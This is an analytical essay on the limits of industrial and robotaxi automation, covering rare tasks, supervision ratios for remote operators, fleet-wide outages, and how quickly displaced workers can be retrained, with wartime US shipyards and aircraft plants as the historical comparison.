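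The next plans were much broader. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, where 4,000 robots would run production, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. The University of Texas' *GM's Plants* reports that GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, and cost $500 million.

IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* retells an industry analyst's account of Hamtramck. Painting robots sprayed each other, machines put parts on the wrong cars because computers sent them wrong instructions, and lines stood still for hours while technicians looked for software faults. According to the University of Texas, the guided vehicles also broke down often, and the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read. The plant manager recalled that simply removing the unproven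 and misapplied technology improved production. Defects per car fell by 73 percent between 1986 and 1991, which he credited mainly to employee involvement.

GM also replaced some of its assembly workers with more expensive technicians. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several car makers, told the Tuck School of Business that the company had cut direct labour but added technicians and huge capital costs.

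GM's failure is weaker evidence against automation than it may seem. The business school describes a "near-$45 billion" automation strategy, but the finance chief it quotes said GM had spent $45 billion on its whole automotive business since 1980. The school also reports that GM made 11.7 cars per employee in 1986 and Toyota 57.7. This comparison overstates the efficiency gap if Toyota bought more of its parts from suppliers, whose workers would not appear in its figure. Poor management and inconsistent processes also hurt GM. Still, GM's record does show that robots could not fix a process that people had not yet made reliable.

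GM is still automating the Hamtramck site, now called Factory Zero. It has installed more than 50 collaborative robots there to attach components to vehicles (Weber, 2026, *Robots Cause a Ruckus in the Motor City*). Some of the fitting work therefore stayed manual for four decades after the plant opened. GM is also testing an AI system that checks every weld, whereas inspectors used to check four parts per shift by hand.

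Tesla repeated some of GM's mistakes with its Model 3 car but recovered within months. Tesla (2018) told shareholders in its first-quarter letter that it had added "too much automation too quickly". Robots were successfully welding bodies, building drive units, and fitting seats, wheels and instrument panels. But automation caused problems in parts of the battery module line, part of the material-handling system, and two steps of final assembly, so Tesla returned to manual or semi-automated work there. It also scrapped a complex network of conveyor belts, Elon Musk said in an interview reported by Fortune (2018). Musk gave investors the further example of a robot that was meant to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018).

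Tesla's final assembly line relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars, which broke down too often. Tesla (2018) reported that it had therefore built another line, laid out like those for its older models. The company reached 5,000 cars a week with this line, up from about 2,000 at the end of March. Stamping, welding, painting, and the assembly of powertrains and battery packs remained highly automated.

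The new line roughly matched the line with the lifters in quality and cost. Final assembly made up only about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components, so removing every worker from it could not have saved much. The company could also hire people faster than it could debug its machines. An industry that had reached its labour ceiling could not hire more people, so its expansion would have to wait until engineers got the machines working.

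In 2026 several Chinese plants are said to run "lights-out", without workers who need the hall lit. In *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Inside the dark factories"), Wu and Hong (2026) report on their visits to two of them for the state news agency Xinhua. At Shenyang Machine Tool, which has converted three workshops, driverless carts bring the workpieces, and robot arms load them into more than ten large machining centres that can run around the clock. This automation is important for self-replication because the plant makes machine tools. At an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel, robots inspect and clean the site, while staff run the whole process from a control room 2 kilometres away.

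Both plants still have staff, but Wu and Hong do not say how many. A supervisor at Shenyang says that one person used to look after one or two machines at most, and that production efficiency has risen by 50 percent. If this means output per worker, making a machine tool still takes two-thirds of the labour it did before. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) describes a Geely plant that can make 300,000 cars a year, but also gives no staff count. According to official Chinese figures, more than 56,000 "smart" factories have reached the basic level, about 9,000 the advanced level, about 500 the excellent level and 15 the leading level. These levels do not measure whether a factory runs without workers, but the figures fit a pattern in which many firms can take the early steps towards automation but few have managed the later ones.

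### Ways around the tail

A robot that learns new tasks from a demonstration or an instruction would not need separate engineering for each one. In the industry with a million workers, the rarest of the million tasks still uses about 139 hours a year. Automating it would pay back within two years if teaching the robot cost less than about $9,700, which would remove the economic case for leaving rare tasks to people. Farboodi and colleagues find a similar result when data from one task improve performance on others. If chains of such spillovers connect all tasks, their model leads to full automation in the long run, however easily tasks substitute for one another. But a small group of data-rich industries may automate quickly while the rest automate later.

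General learning removes the fixed cost, but robots would still have to be reliable at tasks they had rarely or never seen. Under the one-over-rank pattern, after a system had recorded 100,000 randomly chosen tasks, 31 percent of the next ones would be of a new type, and after a million, 15 percent would be. The robots would therefore have to generalise well from related tasks, or at least recognise when to stop and ask for help.

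The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that rare tasks matter much to the need for labour. In *Toward deep automation*, he calls work such as assembling unique parts into specialised machinery "among the most challenging and least important aspects of automation", because it is infrequent and not part of the ongoing flow of production. High-volume production uses simple machines instead of humanoids. For a product that takes 1,000 motions, a factory can build a chain of 1,000 devices that each perform one. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces a thousand times as much per dollar.

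Designing such chains currently takes a lot of skilled labour. Drexler expects AI to do more of the design, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers to make the unique parts with little human work. He accepts that people may still do some tasks, and argues that very large-scale production would make it practical to mass-produce the production machinery. Rare tasks would then become common, as in the calculation with a million types.

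This argument is strong for steady production with few kinds of task. It is weaker if the tail of rare tasks is as long as in the one-over-rank example, where the rarest 900,000 task types each need less than one full-time worker but together make up 16 percent of the work. It is also weaker during fast growth, when building and starting up factories takes a much larger share of labour than usual. Even a task that needs few hours of labour can stop a production line, so the plant cannot run unattended.

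Manufacturers can also redesign a product to eliminate the awkward task, for example by replacing wiring harnesses with rigid conductors. Refrigerator makers avoid handling floppy sheets of insulation by producing foam inside the cavity it fills. Drexler would extend this to whole production systems, with solar panels designed for machines to place and wind turbines designed for smart cranes to assemble.

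Redesigning a product can make it much simpler to assemble. Tesla reports that final assembly of the Model 3 took fewer than 50 steps, about 70 percent fewer than on a conventional line. The car had one standard body frame, where the Model S had more than 80, and its wiring harness weighed half as much as the average. Fewer steps also mean fewer chances of failure. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, cutting a process from 1,000 steps to 300 raises the share of faultless products from 37 to 74 percent.

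Even so, the Model 3 still had a wiring harness, and the company misjudged which steps its robots could handle. Redesign takes engineering time and testing, and it works best for products whose makers control the whole design. Miners cannot redesign an ore body, and repair crews have to work on machines built years ago.

### Signs that the tail is shortening

Total human hours per robot or per tonne would measure automation much better than the share of tasks that machines can do in a demonstration, because the remaining tasks may take most of the hours. The count would have to include technicians, control rooms, contractors and suppliers. If those hours kept falling by the same percentage every year while output grew, the labour ceiling on output would rise exponentially. If each further halving took twice as long as the one before, the remaining tasks would increasingly limit growth. A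 few lights-out plants could provide useful evidence by publishing their staff numbers along with their output.

Stoppage records would help show how many kinds of rare problems still need people. Engineers could sort each human intervention by cause and track how many causes were new to the plant. If new causes soon became rare, engineers could work through a finite list of those that remained. If new causes still appeared at a steady rate after a million interventions, each fix would remove only a small part of the human work.

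It would also help to compare the cost of automating the hundredth task on a robot with the cost of automating the tenth on the same robot, including engineers' time and all the testing needed to reach production reliability. A steep fall would be good evidence that general learning was replacing task-by-task engineering. A long unattended run on one product shows only that the robots can do the common tasks. The most convincing test would be a change of product, because a plant that could switch to a new model without a surge in engineers and manual work would have robots that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

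## Remote operators and how many robots one person can supervise

If a robot can stop safely and call for help when it cannot handle a rare task, someone in an office can look through its cameras and tell it what to do. One operator can then serve many robots without being on site. The number of robots per operator, called the supervision ratio, determines how much human labour the fleet still needs.

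### Driving, advising and watching

With full remote control, the robot copies the operator's every movement. One person can run only one robot at a time, so this method moves the work elsewhere without reducing it, and it adds hours if a job takes longer through a headset than by hand. It can still make sense where a site is dangerous or local workers are scarce.

A robot with remote help on request works alone until it gets stuck. An operator then answers a question or suggests a route, and the robot acts on the response. Waymo's robotaxis work this way, according to the company's *Advice, not control*. Its agents do not watch the cars continuously, and the driving system can reject their advice. Some agents could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training (Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers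 in US robotaxi operations* (2026)). Tesla gives its operators more control, letting them drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Monitoring means watching a fleet whether or not anything is wrong, so the time it takes does not fall as the robots improve. An operator who has to look at each robot for five seconds every minute can monitor at most 12 robots, even if none of them ever fails.

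### From interventions to a ratio

Suppose a robot needs help *r* times an hour and each intervention takes *t* hours. Suppose also that monitoring the robot takes a share *m* of an operator's attention. The most robots that one operator can supervise is then

1/(*m* + *rt*)

If each robot needs one three-minute intervention per hour and no monitoring, it takes up a twentieth of an operator's time, so 20 robots keep the operator fully busy. If the operator must also watch each robot for five seconds a minute, the limit falls to 7.5 robots. Halving the length of interventions reduces the operator's workload as much as halving their number, so a robot that reports its problem clearly is almost as useful as one that has fewer problems.

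If robots work as fast as people and one person supervises 20 of them, the residual share is 5 percent, because each hour of human time supports 20 hours of work. If the robots work at half that speed, the share is 10 percent. These figures cover only supervision. In the earlier example of a robot that needs one hour of human repair for every 200 hours it runs, supervision at a ratio of 20 takes ten times as much labour as repair. Above a ratio of 200, repair would take more labour than supervision.

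A week has 168 hours, so keeping one operator's seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting holidays and sick leave. A workforce of 100 million operators could therefore fill about 24 million seats. At 20 robots per seat, they could keep about 480 million robots running continuously. Under full remote control, where each robot needs its own operator, they could run only about 24 million.

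If such a fleet doubled every year for ten years with a fixed staff, the number of robots per person would have to rise from 20 to about 20,000. Each robot could then need at most one three-minute intervention every six weeks.

### Queues

Operators can reach the full ratio only if each call arrives just as the previous one ends. Real calls arrive at random, so robots wait while operators help others. The table assumes that each robot works for an hour on average before it calls, then stands still until an operator has helped it. Help is assumed to take three minutes on average, but sometimes much longer (own calculation).

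| Robots per operator | One operator alone: average wait | Robots at work | Ten operators sharing calls: average wait | Robots at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 minutes | 92% | Under a second | 95% |
| 15 | 4.2 minutes | 89% | 12 seconds | 95% |
| 20 | 8.3 minutes | 84% | 1.8 minutes | 93% |
| 30 | 28 minutes | 66% | 27 minutes | 67% |

When one operator supervises 20 robots alone, each robot that needs help waits more than eight minutes for three minutes of help. A team of ten operators shortens the wait considerably, because a colleague is often free when one operator is stuck on a hard case. This works only if every operator can help every robot. A fleet with many kinds of robot may need specialists, which splits the team into smaller groups and lengthens the waits.

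Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, shows how much spare time remote agents need to respond quickly. Its cars received remote help for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time in 2023, so an agent who never paused could have supported 25 to 50 cars. Cruise had one agent for every 15 to 20 cars on the road, and agents answered more than 98 percent of calls within three seconds, according to statements to CNBC quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. The agents were therefore busy 30 to 80 percent of the time.

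The more harm a delay does, the fewer robots each operator should supervise. A stalled car blocks traffic, and a stalled robot on an assembly line can stop the whole line, but a robot sorting scrap can wait for half an hour. Giving a lone operator 30 robots instead of 20 leaves more of them idle but raises the number working from 17 to 20. If robots were cheap and operators scarce, owners might let robots wait a long time for help when the work isn't urgent.

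### When many robots stop at once

Queue calculations usually assume that robots fail independently, but a faulty software update can stop them all at once. If 100 operators supervise 1,500 robots and every robot needs three minutes of help, clearing the queue takes 45 minutes. Helping all the robots at once would require 1,500 operators. If this happens once a month, it adds only about 0.1 percent to the average number of interventions, so the risk is almost invisible in the average.

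Waymo had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that this is right. They crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day, and a backlog of requests delayed the answers, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The outage also disrupted the mobile network in places, so some cars lost contact with the agents when demand for them was high. There were 63 reports of cars stopped in intersections, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

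Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). A reserve of remote operators shared between cities would be cheaper than one in each city, since a blackout rarely affects them all, but it would help less if a software fault stopped every car of one make.

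Extra operators may also be slow to clear a jam if they deal with each robot separately. According to a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so someone had to decide which to move first. Robots in a crowded factory aisle could block one another in the same way.

Remote operators could do little to help when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of the local fleet failed at once. A later commentary on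 the Chinese news site Ifeng attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that halted the cars where they were.

More than three months after the fault, most of the Wuhan cars were still parked under covers, according to Ifeng. China's authorisations for robotaxis were in force again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Officials also completed a draft national standard that requires self-driving systems to act sensibly on their own when communications or remote help fail. A factory that relied on remote operators would need a similar fallback, because a safety rule that does no harm when it stops one robot can shut down the plant if it stops them all.

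### What the robotaxi companies report

Robotaxis provide the most detailed public figures on remote help, but each company counts differently:

| Fleet and date | Vehicles per operator | What the figure counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars on the road | Company statement |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet of 3,000, divided by about 70 agents on duty | Division of company figures |
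| WeRide, March 2026 | 40, up from 10 in 2024 | Vehicles per remote assistant, not defined further | Earnings call |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia, 2026 | 3 | Cars per operator | Trade press |
| Pony.ai, 2026 | 20 | Vehicles per operator | Trade press |

WeRide and Pony.ai are Chinese companies. WeRide's chief executive gave the higher WeRide figure in remarks to investors (WeRide 2026). The last two rows come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which cites an industry newsletter.

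Waymo's lead over Cruise is smaller than the table suggests, because many of its 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. Cruise's figure of 15 to 20 counted only cars on the road. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. At average speeds of 12 to 20 miles per hour, that is 1,200 to 2,000 cars in motion, or 17 to 28 for each of the 70 agents on duty (own calculation). Filling those 70 seats round the clock takes about 290 full-time employees, or one for every ten cars in the fleet.

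The saving in labour is still large. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week in February, about 34 for each hour an agent was on duty. If a human taxi driver completes two or three rides an hour, remote help takes 6 to 9 percent of the labour that driving would. This estimate excludes cleaning, charging, repairs and towing.

It also leaves out help from people outside the company. During the San Francisco blackout, police had to get Waymo's cars moved from at least four intersections, and one city employee spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. The head of the city's emergency department complained that her responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*). An operator on another continent cannot lift a fallen robot or pull a jammed part out of a machine, so an industrial fleet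 would need workers on site as well as remote operators.

Fleets also change so quickly that these figures go out of date. In September 2026, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. An empty car may need as much help per mile as a full one, so the labour per mile with a passenger is nearly twice the labour per mile driven.

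None of the ratios comes from an independent count. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) takes Waymo's number of agents from the company's reply to the senator. The best outside evidence is about failures, such as the city's reports of blocked junctions and a federal investigation of an illegal manoeuvre. The Senate investigation could not establish how often the robots need help, because all seven companies it asked refused to disclose the figure.

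The gap between WeRide's ratios in Saudi Arabia and across its fleet matters especially in a growing industry, where more of the robots are at new sites. If nine-tenths of a fleet ran at 40 robots per operator and one-tenth, at new sites, ran at three, the average would be 18. In an economy whose machine stock grew by 70 percent a year, about two-fifths of the machines would be less than a year old. If all of those ran at three per operator and the rest at 40, the average would be below seven. Fast growth could hold the average down even as every site improved, unless robots could use what they had learned at one site at the next.

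### Factories, mines and humanoids

Robotaxi ratios do not transfer directly to industry. A mine, port or warehouse can keep the public out, mark fixed routes and let a stalled machine wait, which should raise the number of robots per operator. But remote operators at these sites may also need to help robots grasp, fit and free objects, which takes longer than confirming that a road is clear. If each robot needed 15 minutes of help every hour, one operator could supervise at most four.

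Fixed industrial equipment is probably easier to supervise than mobile robots. Ansteel's remotely run ore-processing plant shows that such equipment can be operated from a distance, but not how much labour this saves. A useful measure for such a plant would be the number of machines running per person on duty, including crews who clear blockages on site.

Unlike cars, delivery robots can usually stop without danger because they move slowly and travel on pavements. Operators can therefore leave requests for help waiting and work closer to the full ratio of robots per operator. A humanoid carrying a heavy part may not be able to stop as easily because it has to keep its balance.

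Some humanoid demonstrations have relied on much more human control. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Tesla's robots said at a company event in late 2024 that people were assisting them. The article also mentions a widely shared video of a Tesla robot falling over while apparently copying an operator taking off a headset. Demonstrations under full human control can show a robot's physical abilities, but they don't show that it saves labour.

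Reaching a useful ratio of robots to operators would take much more autonomy than such demonstrations show. One operator can supervise only two humanoids if each works alone half the time, and can supervise 20 only if each works alone 95 percent of the time.

### Turning operators' work into training data

Engineers can use each intervention to help prevent later ones. The robot records what its sensors detected before it requested help, what the operator did and what happened afterwards. Engineers discard the bad examples and train the control software to choose the operator's action in similar situations. They then test the new version, often in simulation, and install it on the whole fleet, so one operator's answer can prevent calls from thousands of robots.

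The value of a recording for training robots depends on the type of help the operator gives. Full remote control records a complete movement, including the path of each joint and perhaps the force of the grip. Advice may produce only a yes or no, which can teach a robot to recognise a closed lane but not to plug in a cable. Full remote control takes the most labour, but it also provides the richest data for teaching physical skills. A company might reasonably start with one operator per robot to train its robots, even though it loses money on the work itself.

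As robots improve, each one produces fewer recordings of operator interventions, but a growing fleet can make up for this. If the number of robots doubles while each robot's intervention rate halves, operators handle the same number of calls and produce the same amount of data.

The number of operators stays constant only if the intervention rate falls as fast as the fleet grows, and a long tail of rare tasks could make that difficult. In the earlier example with a million types of task, 31 percent of new tasks were of an unfamiliar type after 100,000 recordings, and 15 percent after a million. If robots needed help only with unfamiliar types, that tenfold increase in experience would halve the rate. A fleet that doubled every year would gain that experience in a little over three years, but it would also be ten times as large and need about five times as many operators. After ten million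 recordings, robots would have seen most of the types and the rate would fall below 3 percent (own calculation), so the first few doublings could be the hardest to staff.

No company has published a data series showing how fast intervention rates fall. WeRide's fourfold improvement is the closest available evidence, but it compares only two figures, and they measure the number of cars per remote agent rather than how often cars request help. That ratio could rise because the cars need less help, agents work faster, or the company accepts longer waits.

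Cruise's reported reliance on people rose instead. *Remote human supervision may be required for autonomous vehicles* (GM Authority, 2022) put it at less than 1 percent of driving time in 2022, compared with 2 to 4 percent a year later. The cars had not necessarily become worse, because the company may have changed its definition or moved into harder traffic. A rate is informative only for a fixed kind of work, so a fair test would follow robots doing the same tasks at the same sites and count both calls and minutes of help per hour of operation.

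Companies may also stop trying to reduce how often their robots need help. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in 2023 that help was already rare enough that further reductions would bring little "cost benefit" (Gizmodo). If an operator costs $20 an hour and serves 20 cars, supervision costs $1 per car-hour, and halving the calls saves only 50 cents. Vogt's reasoning makes sense for a company that can hire freely, but in an industry short of operators, halving the calls would let the same operators supervise twice as many cars.

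### Delay, attention and skill

Delay limits what an operator can safely do. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. An image has to reach the agent and a command has to travel back, so the round trip takes at least about 300 or 500 milliseconds. In that time, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 4 or nearly 7 metres, and a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels 15 or 25 centimetres. That is far too much for the hand to fit a connector without automatic control of the final movement.

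The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no accepted limit for remote advice. Average one-way delays at the companies it questioned ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. These differences hardly matter for a robot that has already stopped, because the operator needs several seconds to understand the scene. Better explanations from the robot would therefore save more time than a faster network.

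Remote help is least useful when a mistake unfolds quickly. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian for 20 feet. By the time the remote agents received a three-second video, the car had already misclassified the collision and begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). A factory robot also has to avoid hitting people without waiting for an operator's response, so remote operators cannot replace reliable onboard safety systems.

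Operators also make mistakes. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. If each robot made one call an hour and operators answered one call in 10,000 wrongly, a fleet of a million robots would receive 100 wrong answers an hour.

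Attention is a particular problem for monitoring. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Alarms reduce the need to watch, but the operator then has to make sense of an unfamiliar situation without having followed what led to it. More reliable robots make this harder because the easy requests for help disappear first, leaving the unusual ones.

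Operators can lose skill even if they stay busy. Someone who used to clear the same jam every day may see it once a year when robots handle most cases. Extra operators kept for emergencies may also have little real work between emergencies. Simulated faults could keep operators in practice, but training hours add to the labour that the fleet needs.

### Operators in other countries

A company can hire remote operators in places where wages are lower and workers more plentiful. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. According to Sims, Filipino workers oversaw most of the orders at Presto Automation's "autonomous" drive-throughs, and workers in India monitored customers in Amazon's checkout-free shops. Operators in several time zones can also cover the night without working night shifts.

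Of the seven American self-driving companies in the Senate investigation, only Waymo used overseas operators. It requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Senator Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable" and asked the road safety regulator to investigate. Factory robots don't drive on public roads, so using overseas operators for them might draw fewer objections, but governments could still refuse to let foreign workers control machines in power plants or chip factories.

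Hiring operators abroad raises the limit on the number of robots by a fixed factor. If a country with 10 million available operators could recruit another 90 million elsewhere, it could support ten times as many robots, which is a little over three doublings. Each robot would still need the same hours of help, and other countries building their own robots would compete for the same people.

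## Moving workers into the tasks that remain

Binder's 20-fold expansion, in which people still do one task in 20, depends on freed workers taking up that task. A displaced clerk might learn to supervise robots from a desk fairly soon. But wiring a plant, repairing a press or starting up a chemical works requires skilled people on site, and most of the workers whom automation frees will lack those skills.

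### From higher pay to an empty pool

Employers who run short of people in one trade usually begin with longer hours. Going from 40 to 60 hours a week adds 50% more labour, which an economy that doubles every year would use up in seven months. Employers also raise pay, which brings back people who have the skill but have retired or work elsewhere. After that they have to train newcomers, and often move them to where the work is. They can add no more workers once everyone able and willing to do the job is doing it.

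Training is the slow step. Suppose machines have taken over everything except installing industrial wiring, a trade that takes two years to learn and employs 1 percent of a workforce of 100 million, or a million people. If output is to double every year, the economy needs 2 million installers after one year and 4 million after two. People who start training when the shortage appears cannot help until the end of the second year, so output stays flat until then. Catching up at that point requires 3 million trainees, three for every qualified installer. To keep doubling every year, the economy has to maintain that ratio.

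The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level if a new class begins every two years and teaching takes no time away from work (own calculation):

| Years after the shortage appears | Doubling every year | Three trainees per installer | Two trainees | One trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 27 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 100 | 81 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 32 |

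The number of available workers sets the limit of 100, but teaching capacity matters more in the early years. With one trainee per installer, output after six years is an eighth of what it could have been, although 84 million people have not begun to learn the trade. If only one worker in ten can or will learn it, the limit falls to 10, and the economy with three trainees per installer reaches that limit by the fourth year.

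These numbers depend heavily on the length of training. American electricians usually train as apprentices for four or five years. To double their number every year with a four-year apprenticeship, each qualified electrician would need 15 apprentices. Chip-plant technicians can take entry courses of 8 to 10 weeks, so one trainee for every eight technicians would be enough. But full qualification takes two years, so a plant staffed this way would have many beginners and few people who could deal with an unusual fault.

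### How American war plants found their workers

The United States expanded its shipyards and aircraft plants between 1940 and 1943 at about the speed in question. The shipyard figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. The aircraft figures, from Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, cover the main makers of airframes, engines and propellers:

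| Date | Shipyard workers | Aircraft workers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1940 | 137,000 | 78,000 |
| December 1940 | 242,000 | 178,000 |
| December 1941 | 556,000 | 423,000 |
| December 1942 | 1.41 million | 970,000 |
| December 1943 | 1.72 million | 1.31 million |
| August 1944 | 1.53 million | 1.14 million |

The shipyard and aircraft workforces both more than doubled in 1941 and again in 1942. Growth then dropped to 22 percent in the shipyards and 35 percent in the aircraft plants. Airframe plants added 43,000 workers a month in late 1942 but only 19,000 a month in 1943. Levenson attributes this slowdown to a tighter labour market and to plants having nearly all the staff they needed.

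Employers managed this mainly by splitting each craft into single operations that a beginner could learn quickly, because there were not enough craftsmen to hire. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*, a case study from a government programme that advised war plants, describes how the Wright Corporation planned to staff a factory of 10,000 people in Ohio. Most of the machining had to be accurate to two ten-thousandths of an inch. A trainee spent one week on blueprints, measuring instruments and shop mathematics, three weeks learning a single machine, and six to eight weeks working beside an experienced operator. With training that short, an industry can double its workforce every year while keeping one trainee for every six or seven workers.

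Wright also sent 15 young men to its parent plant for eight weeks to learn how to make the sand cores used in casting cylinder heads, then brought them back to teach the next group. It expected new groups to reach about half of full efficiency after four weeks, and it expected the foundry to have all the skilled people it needed within five or six months.

Other employers took similar steps. The Brooklyn Navy Yard lengthened hours, cut leave, lowered entry requirements and simplified jobs, according to *The BNY in the Inter-War Era Labor History*. The shipyards in South Portland, Maine, offered more than 60 positions with 30 days of training each, according to the Historical Marker Project's *The Work Force*. Clerical and service workers retrained for production. The Social Security Administration judged that many people leaving short courses in welding, riveting or sheet-metal work were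 fairly well equipped for simple jobs.

Supervisors were harder to produce, so Wright took more than 200 supervisors and other key people from its existing factories. Its parent plant had grown from 2,900 to 18,000 workers in five years, and at times the plant had to stop promoting people because some departments had lost too many.

Many recruits also left. In 1943, private shipyards hired 133 people for every 100 on the payroll, while 119 left, 78 of them by quitting. More than 80,000 people worked at the South Portland yards at some point, although shipyard employment in the area was about 28,000 in the busiest month that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists. An industry with such turnover has to train far more people than it adds to its workforce. The trainee ratios above do not account for these losses.

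Workers moved for jobs, and employers also moved jobs closer to workers. Shipyard employment rose sevenfold on the Atlantic coast, more than 30-fold on the Gulf and Pacific coasts, and 45-fold on inland rivers, though from a tiny base. The share of airframe workers in coastal plants fell from 95 to 61 percent, partly because the government feared attacks on the coasts. A growing machine industry could likewise build assembly plants where workers are available, but copper mines have to be where the ore is.

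### Did the new workers produce?

Aircraft makers delivered about 4 million pounds of airframe a month in early 1941 and 100 million in 1944, a 25-fold rise in a little over three years. The number of workers in airframe plants grew not quite sixfold, and the weight delivered per worker grew 4.6-fold. The real gain per worker was smaller, because subcontractors came to do a fifth of the airframe work and the count leaves out their employees.

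Liberty ships, the standard wartime freighters, show a similar improvement. Each yard's first ten ships took an average of 1.31 million hours of work per ship, and ships 291 to 300 took 384,000. But only the four largest yards built that many, and they had started at about 1.04 million hours, so their improvement was 2.7-fold rather than 3.4-fold (own calculation). Experience was one cause, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also credits spacious sites, cranes that could lift 80 tons, and welding in place of riveting.

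*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) uses records from individual aircraft production lines and finds that higher government orders raised productivity, mostly in plants that were already near full capacity. These plants were short of workers and equipment, so they had the strongest reason to improve. They adopted better production methods, sent work to other firms and reduced absenteeism. This supports the view that a labour shortage leads factories to make changes that partly relieve it.

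Manufacturing as a whole did worse. Its total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined, fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944, about a tenth over the three years (Field 2023, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*). Conversable Economist's *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (2023) lists shortages, hoarding and stop-start production among the causes. Plants learned a lot between 1942 and 1943, but not enough to make up for the previous year's losses, and another round of product changes lowered productivity again in 1944.

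The two findings are compatible. A shipyard that builds 300 copies of one ship gets much better at building it, while an economy that switches most of its factories to new products at once loses output during the switch. A machine industry would gain most from new workers if it copied one factory design many times. If it kept redesigning its robots to eliminate manual steps, as it would need to for other reasons, its workers would have to start learning again with each redesign.

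The war is a favourable case in some respects. The country began with high unemployment, and more women became production workers. Shipyards had hardly ever hired women for this work, but women made up 11.5 percent of the wage earners in private yards by late 1944 and 40 percent of the workforce in airframe plants. The two industries employed fewer than 4 million people at their peak, but four more doublings would have required more workers than the country had.

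The larger difference is in the kind of work. War plants turned skilled jobs into short, identical operations, which are the ones robots take over first. People in a nearly automated supply chain are left with work that engineers have failed to break down in this way, such as finding a fault in an unfamiliar machine or fitting pipes in a half-built plant. The wartime record therefore shows that millions of people will change jobs quickly, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they can learn the jobs that would be left.

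Evidence from displaced workers in peacetime is also less encouraging. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied experienced workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at shrinking firms in the 1980s. Years later, these workers still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have. In later research on displaced workers, the same economists found that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women, which was not enough to make up for losses of that size. The losses might be smaller in a boom, when employers are desperate for workers, but skill built up in one job clearly does not carry over in full to the next.

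### Lending a novice an expert's knowledge

AI might shorten the training for varied work such as repair and installation, as splitting up jobs did for mass production. A novice wears a headset or props up a phone, and the AI identifies the equipment from the camera picture. It then shows which terminal to connect or which bolt to loosen, watches the step, and points out a mistake before the novice switches on the power. The AI can give different instructions for every job, so the work doesn't have to be repetitive.

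Guidance supplies knowledge but not manual skill, so a novice who knows exactly where a weld should go may still make a bad one. Guidance would probably help most in fault-finding, inspection and assembly from drawings, where the hard part is knowing what to do. It would help less in welding, pulling heavy cable or working by touch in a space the camera can't see.

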